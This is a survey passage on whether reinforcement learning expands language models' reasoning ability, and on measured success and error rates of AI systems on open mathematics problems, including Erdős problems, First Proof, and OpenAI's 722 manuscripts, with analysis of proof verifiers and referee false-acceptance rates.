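### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning clearly makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that before this training, a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training might raise its success rate to 80% on six of them and lower it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 then rises from 5% to 48%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

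In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They conclude that training made the models more dependable on problems they could already solve but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

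With hundreds of attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 school-level problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. For a harder contest, they found one for five of six problems. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a full set of tests.

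Imitation did extend what a model could solve when it had a better solver to copy. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. This method doesn't directly help with an open problem, because there is no solution to copy.

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and by this measure a trained model stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers did some manual checks. Model judges accepted much unsound work in Petrov's test, so this evidence is weaker than if humans had marked everything.

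*ProRL*, a 2025 Nvidia paper, raises a different objection, that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. Its method trains for longer on a wider mix of problems. Training discourages the model from straying from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, and ProRL periodically resets that copy. The researchers reported that the trained model solved problems the base model could not, especially where the base model was weak. *What Broke & Why* describes a smaller test of ordinary training, in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but they had not tried the ProRL method, and 30 problems are too few to settle the general question.

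Newer studies still have mixed results. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on tasks that require using tools over several turns. On a simulated shopping task, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version solved 56%. The finished version solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, compared with none for the base version, but it never solved 44% of them, compared with 12.4% for the base version. The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so the losses may come partly from supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

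*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite result for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts at each, compared with 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved and failed on only one that the starting model had solved. *KARL* (2026) also claims that training added new ability, because its trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish this, since base models often catch up only after tens or hundreds.

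If reinforcement learning only made a model choose its most probable answers more often, lowering the temperature should have much the same effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method that favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. It raised accuracy by two to four percentage points on an easier mathematics test but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 10% to 19.3%. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) likewise found that rewarding correct answers helped much more than only favouring probable ones. The model's own probabilities may lack the information about correctness that a reward provides.

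The changes that training makes can be small. In another test, Zhang, Lu and their colleagues let the base model write the solution but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution once a small share of the tokens were chosen for it. The experiment doesn't show how often it would choose those tokens itself.

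Chess is easier to study closely because researchers can read off the probability a model gives each move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games and worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised correct moves from near-zero probability, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models.

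With more training, models can learn correct moves that appear more rarely in their training data. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied small models in a text game where a key usually opens a chest. After two failures with the key, the better choice is to try another tool, such as a hammer. When the training games showed that switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

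The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and succeeded. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. Runs that learned usually switched on all nine kinds of obstacle in the test, and one run did so even on an obstacle for which it had never tried the alternative tool during training.

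These models had at most 85 million parameters, so the threshold of 35 may not apply to large ones, but rare successes would slow the learning of any model trained this way. If a model would solve an open problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Practising on that problem alone would be far too slow, so most of the improvement would have to come from easier related problems, such as the variations that AlphaProof used.

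## Open problems in mathematics: success rates when every attempt is counted

A model that rarely solves open problems can still have many successes if its developers try enough problems. To judge how far to trust its next answer, a reader also needs to know its failure rate. Several studies published since January 2026 report this rate. They tested reasoning models or programs built on them, so their results concern imitation combined with reinforcement learning.

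### Why announced successes give no rate

Suppose people try a model on 10,000 open problems and it solves 500. If they write papers on all 500 successes but only 200 of the failures, the model's success rate in those papers is 71% (500 of 700), but its real success rate is 5% (500 of 10,000).

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) found the same percentage in real papers. They collected 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026, and in 1,712 of them the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics. These papers covered 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 of the problems, or 71%, as fully resolved. The real success rate could be far lower, because mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem that a model failed to solve. Jin and colleagues also used a language model to extract the claims and did not check the proofs.

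*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises four weaknesses that Terence Tao identified in the evidence that AI models can solve open problems, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Mathematicians may have guided the model, and some or all of the solution may already have been in the literature. According to Liu, OpenAI did give a rough total in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. A success rate can't be calculated from a single proof, even one as important as that of the Riemann hypothesis.

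### Retrieval and discovery

Paul Erdős posed many mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the problems marked open. GPT-5 had found these solutions in published papers that the website did not yet list.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe these searches in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They explain that "open" on the website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one. GPT-5 also found published partial results on ten other problems.

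Retrieval like this is useful because a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. But discovery takes a different ability. The model has to construct an argument that nobody has checked, rather than recognise that a known theorem, with a proof people can already read, answers the question.

A model can also reproduce an argument from its training data without searching for it or identifying its source. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call this "subconscious plagiarism". Neither readers nor the model's developers can easily tell such an argument from a new one.

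### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues work with Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them with a verifier that also works in ordinary language, and revises them. In December 2025 they ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. They selected the answers in three steps:

1. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct.
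2. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly reduced these to 27.
3. Specialists examined the 27 and accepted 13 as correct answers to the intended problems.

The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct as meant, but already solved in the literature | 9 |
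| Correct as meant and apparently new | 4 |

Some accounts give five new solutions instead of four because the count changed as the paper was revised. The team once counted nine, and the number fell as its members and outside experts found earlier solutions. It fell again after the paper became public, and the version of 5 February 2026 gives four. Two of these are full solutions, and the other two each answer one part of a multi-part problem.

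Four new results from 700 problems is a rate of about 0.6%. This rate applies only to the website's list at the time, which included problems that someone had already solved and problems with faulty statements. Aletheia's verifier may also have rejected correct answers that no one then read.

About two-thirds of the answers that the verifier passed were wrong, but the share of all wrong answers that it passed may be much lower. If Aletheia wrote one wrong answer to each of the 488 problems that dropped out at the first step, the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of about 22%. When correct answers are rare, even a good verifier can pass more wrong answers than right ones. For example, if a model solves 14 of 700 problems and its verifier accepts all 14 correct answers along with 5% of the 686 wrong ones, the user receives 14 right answers and about 34 wrong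 ones.

Most of the 50 misreadings occurred because a term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's website. In other cases the problem statement was wrong. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, and the website copied his wording accurately. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version, which was non-trivial.

Formal proofs would have caught the 137 flawed answers, as the mathematician Joseph Myers pointed out on a Lean community forum (2026). He added that they would be less help in deciding whether a result is interesting. A formal proof also wouldn't show that a result is new, and Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature took longer than anything else. Problem 1089, for instance, was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question. Problem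 397 was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Experts also disagreed about whether Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 was a complete proof. At an important point, it relied on what it called "standard comparison theorems". Four mathematicians accepted this and a fifth did not, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team used the answer from a later run instead. Feng and colleagues consider this problem the most interesting of the four, though their experts thought none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself.

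### Conjectures about integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists sequences of whole numbers, such as the primes, and conjectures about them. A Google DeepMind team had a model select 500 of the conjectures and translate them into Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 492 of these. Each model had one attempt, with a limit of $50, to prove or disprove each conjecture.

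Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system, had solved only 44 of the same conjectures. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the spending limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44. The share solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

The conjectures Claude Opus 4.8 solved cost an average of $10 each. Including its 345 failed attempts raises the cost to about $127 per solved conjecture, if each failure used the full $50.

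These rates are high partly because the conjectures were not famous. The DeepMind team had told the model that selected them to avoid famous open problems, and the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequences in 47% of the conjectures. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. Many may have stayed open because few people had tried to prove them.

Some of the Lean statements may also differ from the original conjectures. The DeepMind team found no such errors among the 44 that its own system solved, but Adamczewski did not check the rest. When he ran Claude Opus 4.8's proofs through a second checker, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because five formal statements had a technical defect.

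Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not raise their scores. This suggests the models were not mainly looking up answers. However, the papers dated from 2022 or earlier, and the models had probably learned from many of them in training.

### FrontierMath Erdős

For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. The models again had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, and the checker accepted only a proof of exactly the trusted statement.

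A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two problems concerns how many primes divide the sums of pairs of numbers in a set. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums of two different members are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes that divide them are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for any set of n whole numbers, the number of such primes is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than log n, and Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n. The solution to the other problem disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them).

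The 95% confidence interval for a score of two out of 68 runs from under 1% to about 10%, and the difference between scores of two and zero could easily be due to luck. Repeated attempts give better evidence that Astra was ahead of the four other models. It solved these two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, six at one and four at the other, while the other models failed on both.

Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the conjectures. These included problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931. Astra disproved it during the main test, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that solution because it cost $405 at actual prices, which was over the intended limit. The test software had calculated costs with lower placeholder prices, so it did not stop the attempt at the limit.

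Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, two to five at each, and all of them failed. The whole set of attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems. Making more attempts produced more solutions, but raised the average cost per solved problem from about $10,000 in the main test to about $44,000.

The scores may understate what the models can do in ordinary mathematics. Lean's main library lacks many standard results, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalizing it. Bloom also chose the problems according to his own interests, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, warns that Erdős problems are not a sample of all mathematics.

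### First Proof: unpublished problems with known solutions

First Proof instead used problems that researchers had solved in their own work but had not published. Models could not have learned the solutions from text, but every problem was known to have a fairly short proof.

The first round, in February 2026, used the ten research lemmas mentioned earlier. OpenAI's model solved about five and Aletheia solved six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) confirms that the company tried all ten. The organisers let anyone work on the lemmas for a week and did not grade the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some submitted solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped the models.

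The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves and reported it in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university programs that call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Thirty expert referees, at least two per solution, graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

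Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry. The organisers had tried the problems on several current models in advance, and none of those models had solved any of the ten selected problems in up to 30 minutes.

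Referees often complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. The referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set based on these solutions. The set excludes one system's error-filled proofs and any proofs on which the referees disagreed. This left 16 of about 30 proofs, of which 13 were flawed and three were correct.

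In October 2026 the organisers released the results of a third round, again with ten problems, a 24-hour limit and two or three referees per solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the numbers of correct solutions:

| System | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
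| Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize, which uses open models | 0 |

Siege submitted solutions to only five problems, and three were right. A user who has to check every proof may prefer a system that declines some problems to one that always submits an answer.

### Comparing the rates

The studies gave very different success rates:

| Test | Problems | Limit | Verifier | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
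| Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems marked open | One run over a week | A model, then mathematicians | 13, of which 4 were new |
| OEIS Open | 492 conjectures | $50 each | Lean | 147 (best model) |
| OEIS Open, random subset | 100 conjectures | $200 each | Lean | 44 (best model) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | $300 each | Lean | 2 (best model) |
| First Proof, first round | 10 unpublished lemmas | One week | Informal expert review | About 5 (OpenAI), 6 (Aletheia) |
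| First Proof, second round | 10 unpublished problems | 24 hours for all | Expert referees | 7 (four systems combined) |
| First Proof, third round | 10 unpublished problems | 24 hours for all | Expert referees | 9 (best system) |

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third round but two of 68 (3%) in FrontierMath Erdős. Because the First Proof round had only ten problems, the model's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but even 35% is far above its rate on FrontierMath Erdős.

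The choice of problems probably explains most of this gap. People had already found short proofs for the First Proof problems. Mathematicians have worked on many of the Erdős conjectures for decades without success, and nobody knows how long a proof would be or whether one exists. In First Proof, Astra could also search the web and write its proofs in ordinary language. We can't tell how much each difference mattered, because the tests differed in all these ways at once.

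A model's success rate on solved problems is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on open ones, even when those solutions are absent from the training data. The OEIS results suggest that open problems can also differ greatly in how much attention they have received, from decades of work to almost none.

Another way to test models on open problems is to ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties, as HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems do. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a general proof, and that a search for an object can't succeed if the object doesn't exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

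### The unit-distance disproof

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, but a square grid can have more if we choose its spacing well.

In a grid with spacing 1, each point far enough from the edge has eight others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid makes the chosen distance equal to 1.

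The number of neighbours doubles because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Each of these primes splits into two Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step of the required length, so each additional prime doubles the number of steps.

But each new prime is larger than the last, and the steps have to fit inside the grid. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the number of pairs is always at most

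n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

According to Liu, the disproof uses number fields, which are systems of numbers that include the Gaussian integers and much larger ones, together with an argument named after Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. A construction from these ingredients can work as follows:

1. Replace the Gaussian integers with a suitable number field of degree 2d. In such a field, a single small prime can split into d pairs of factors instead of one pair.
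2. Choose one factor from each pair. This gives up to 2^d combinations from the same small prime, though not every combination yields a usable step.
3. Take as points the numbers in the field whose coordinates are below a fixed size, and use one complex coordinate of each to place it in the plane. This gives about A^d points.
4. Use the Golod–Shafarevich theorem to find such fields for larger and larger d while A stays fixed. If enough combinations are usable, each point has on average about B^d neighbours at distance one, for some fixed B greater than 1.

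With n = A^d, the number of pairs is then about

n · B^d = n^(1 + log B / log A).

For example, if A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would stay at about 1.1 no matter how large n became, but the conjecture requires it to approach 1.

Nine mathematicians checked the model's proof and wrote an explanation of it. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a leading journal because the method was new for this problem. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem itself dates from 1964. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

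### Recombining known methods

The unit-distance disproof used an old theorem from another field. Many other successes were closer to earlier work on the same problem. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, helped solve four Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro and stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Bloom likewise says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

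In the second round of First Proof, three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Some of their solutions reused his terms and even the labels in his argument without citing him. But on a problem about random differential equations, one system found a correct and apparently new approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

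But human research often recombines existing ideas too. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often do this, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Tao speaks of how far earlier literature has "contaminated" a problem. At the most contaminated end, a model repeats a published solution. Towards the other end, Adamczewski and Bloom explain, it combines known techniques in a way that can count as genuine research.

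One of Astra's later solutions shows how simple a missed argument can be. According to the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without loops. For k = 3, a graph with more than n/2 lines must have two lines that meet at a point.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. List the n points in every possible order, and for each order count the points that share a line with the first one. If the graph has m lines, the total is 2m · (n − 1)!, since each line contributes (n − 1)! orders for each of its two ends. A separate step-by-step argument shows that if the graph lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2) · n!. Then

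2m · (n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) · n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree. The proof uses only long-known methods, counting and induction, but nobody had combined them in this way in more than sixty years.

Barreto's and Bloom's remarks are compatible, because both accept that the models mostly work with known methods. Whether that counts as discovery depends on how hard the combination of methods was to find, which experts can need a long time to judge. Bloom regards the solutions to the unit-distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems as a watershed. He has not yet decided how Astra's most difficult solution, to a problem about the growth of certain graphs, relates to the extensive earlier work on that problem.

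Success rates on stated problems also leave out a large part of research. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, writes that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder for him than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether models can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

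## The 722 OpenAI manuscripts: errors in proofs written in ordinary language

Lean automatically checked whether each proof in FrontierMath Erdős was correct, but people have to read proofs written in ordinary language to check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of this second kind, all written by a model it had not released.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the manuscripts as new results on open problems. The company put them in a public GitHub repository, sorted into 372 groups. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a group can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The 722 manuscripts are therefore not solutions to 722 different problems.

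The model tried about 4,000 problems. If each group solved exactly one of them, the success rate would be 9.3%. The real rate could be lower, because some results are only partial solutions and some proofs may be wrong. It could also be higher, because the model may have solved problems that OpenAI didn't publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

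It is also unclear where the problems came from. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), an overview from 29 November. If so, the 4,000 problems may include many that nobody had tried to solve, like some of the conjectures about integer sequences.

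Other manuscripts concern famous problems. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and another offers an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true if the proof announced in November holds, but OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

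OpenAI says it obtained most of the results with one fixed procedure, which on average used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It has not named the model or published the prompts. Its reasoning models generally combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the errors in the manuscripts to imitation alone.

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each group has one main result, about 216 have no formal proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warns that some results without formal proofs may have problems.

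### Errors found so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, one day after the release. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of reports on withdrawn research, explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument. A construction is a method for building an object with certain properties, and if it fails, every proof that needs the object fails too.

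Sources disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. According to Infobae, Scientific American reported that the withdrawals came after experts detected a significant error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that researchers found errors in some papers, but credits OpenAI with finding this one. An outside reader may have reported a problem that OpenAI then confirmed, though none of these sources describes that. Either way, OpenAI's checks before publication missed the error.

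OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation. According to an article in The Conversation, cited by Infobae, flaws in some of the corrected manuscripts had invalidated their conclusions. The overview of 29 November still lists three withdrawals.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure doesn't estimate how many contain errors, because specialists could have read only a small part of the collection in a day. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so errors will tend to cluster. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error affected three manuscripts and expects readers to find more.

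The reported errors are of familiar kinds. Here are some simple examples:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign | The equation x² + x + 1 = 0 has no real solutions because 1 − 4 is negative. Writing 1 + 4 instead "proves" that it has two. |
| Missing assumption | If ab = ac, then b = c, but only if a is not zero. |
| Reversed condition | Every multiple of 4 is even, but an even number need not be a multiple of 4. |
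| Misquoted result | A theorem covers finite graphs, and the proof applies it to an infinite one. |

Human mathematicians make all of these mistakes, and some get past journal referees. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, report that a program called OSVerify found mistakes in papers published by leading mathematical journals. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker based on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers.

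The model therefore makes the same kinds of mistake as people do. A referee who doubts a step in a human paper can ask the author what it means, but Liu notes that these manuscripts credit "OpenAI" and name no human authors.

Proofs can also have faults that a formal check can't find, such as missing citations. In August 2026 OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an earlier unreleased model, all with proofs in Lean. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. OpenAI's press release had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years.

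### How a good referee can accept mostly wrong proofs

Suppose a referee accepts 95% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones. As with Aletheia's verifier, whether a reader can trust the accepted proofs depends on how many of the submissions were right to begin with. If p is the share of submissions that are right, a the share of right proofs the referee accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, then

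share of accepted proofs that are right = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 submissions:

| Submissions that are right | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,550 | 50 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 3% | 285 | 485 | 37% |

The referee is equally careful in every row. So a checking method that a user has found reliable on textbook problems, which a model nearly always solves, can badly mislead that user on open problems.

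In the last row, the referee could accept only about one in 650 wrong proofs if 95% of the accepted proofs are to be right. If a second referee must also approve each proof, and the two make independent mistakes, the share of accepted proofs that are right rises from 37% to 92%. But if the second referee misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, the share rises only to 48%.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's selection. Suppose the model wrote an answer to each of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI chose 372 of them. For 95% of the chosen answers to be right, OpenAI's checks could have let through no more than about 19 of more than 3,600 wrong answers, or roughly one in 200. Lean can achieve this for the results that have formal proofs, but the others would need an extremely good referee.

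Mathematicians normally have some idea of how likely a proof is to be correct before they start reading, because they know the author's earlier work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Deleting such emails saves time when most papers from strangers are wrong, but it would also discard a correct proof by an unfamiliar model.

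### Models as referees

A model can read hundreds of long proofs far faster than a person can. The simplest way to have it check one is to give it the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is right. This can work poorly when the model judges its own work, as o3-mini did in Petrov's olympiad test. Nie and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often could not find an error in an argument but could correct it once told where it was.

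This result suggested a way to improve refereeing. Looking for an error means searching the whole proof, while checking a suspected error means examining one claim. OSVerify therefore gives the two tasks to separate steps:

1. The proposer splits the proof into two parts, and usually splits each part again. It examines the whole proof and each part, and lists anything that might be wrong.
2. The validator receives the problem, the whole proof and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The program repeats this 16 times for each suspected error.
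3. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any suspected error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the proposer lists three suspected errors, which receive 2, 5 and 13 out of 16 votes for being serious. The score is then 13/16, or 81%, so OSVerify rejects the proof if the threshold is 60%.

OSVerify rejects a proof if the validator confirms even one error, so the validator has to be accurate. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of nonexistent errors and the proposer listed 20 for each correct proof, OSVerify would reject about 18% of correct proofs. Listing more suspected errors catches more wrong proofs but also makes OSVerify more likely to reject correct ones.

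Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with simpler methods on three collections of proofs. Putnam100 comes from an American university contest. Hard2Verify contains answers by models to difficult problems, with errors marked by specialists. FirstProof-Eval uses solutions to the First Proof research problems. The team raised the rejection threshold until each method rejected at most 5% of the right proofs, and then counted the wrong ones. The table gives the false acceptance rates with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025:

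| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |

A rate of 100% means that the method rejected too many correct proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept everything. More votes helped only up to a point, since voting can't catch an error that the model usually misses.

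For the last row, the team trained the validator by reinforcement learning to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. The improvement was largest on Putnam100 and small on the research proofs, perhaps partly because the training data included other Putnam problems. Putnam100 also pairs official solutions with wrong answers written by models, so a verifier might learn to tell them apart by style.

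Even the best rate on research proofs, 38%, is far above the 5% in the earlier example. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the resulting work. In the notation above, a human expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − p)·f / (p·a)

accepted proofs to find one that is right. If 3% of the proofs are right, the expert reads about 23 with the vote, 15 with OSVerify and 14 with the trained validator. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, the number would be 2.7.

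These rates probably overstate the errors of current referees, because the team deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. Two other features of the test tend to make the rates too low. The team chose the thresholds on the same proofs it used to measure the results. FirstProof-Eval also contains only 35 correct proofs, so a 5% limit allows a method to reject only one, and its true rate of rejecting correct proofs could be as high as 15%.

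OSVerify's validator can also check errors suggested by other methods, such as pseudo-formalization, which divides a proof into self-contained blocks and checks each one. On Hard2Verify, the two together accepted 5.6% of the wrong proofs while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones. These rates are close to those of the referee in the earlier example, but Hard2Verify consists of contest-level proofs, where wrong arguments are easier to detect than in research.

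### Mistakes in eleven of eleven manuscripts

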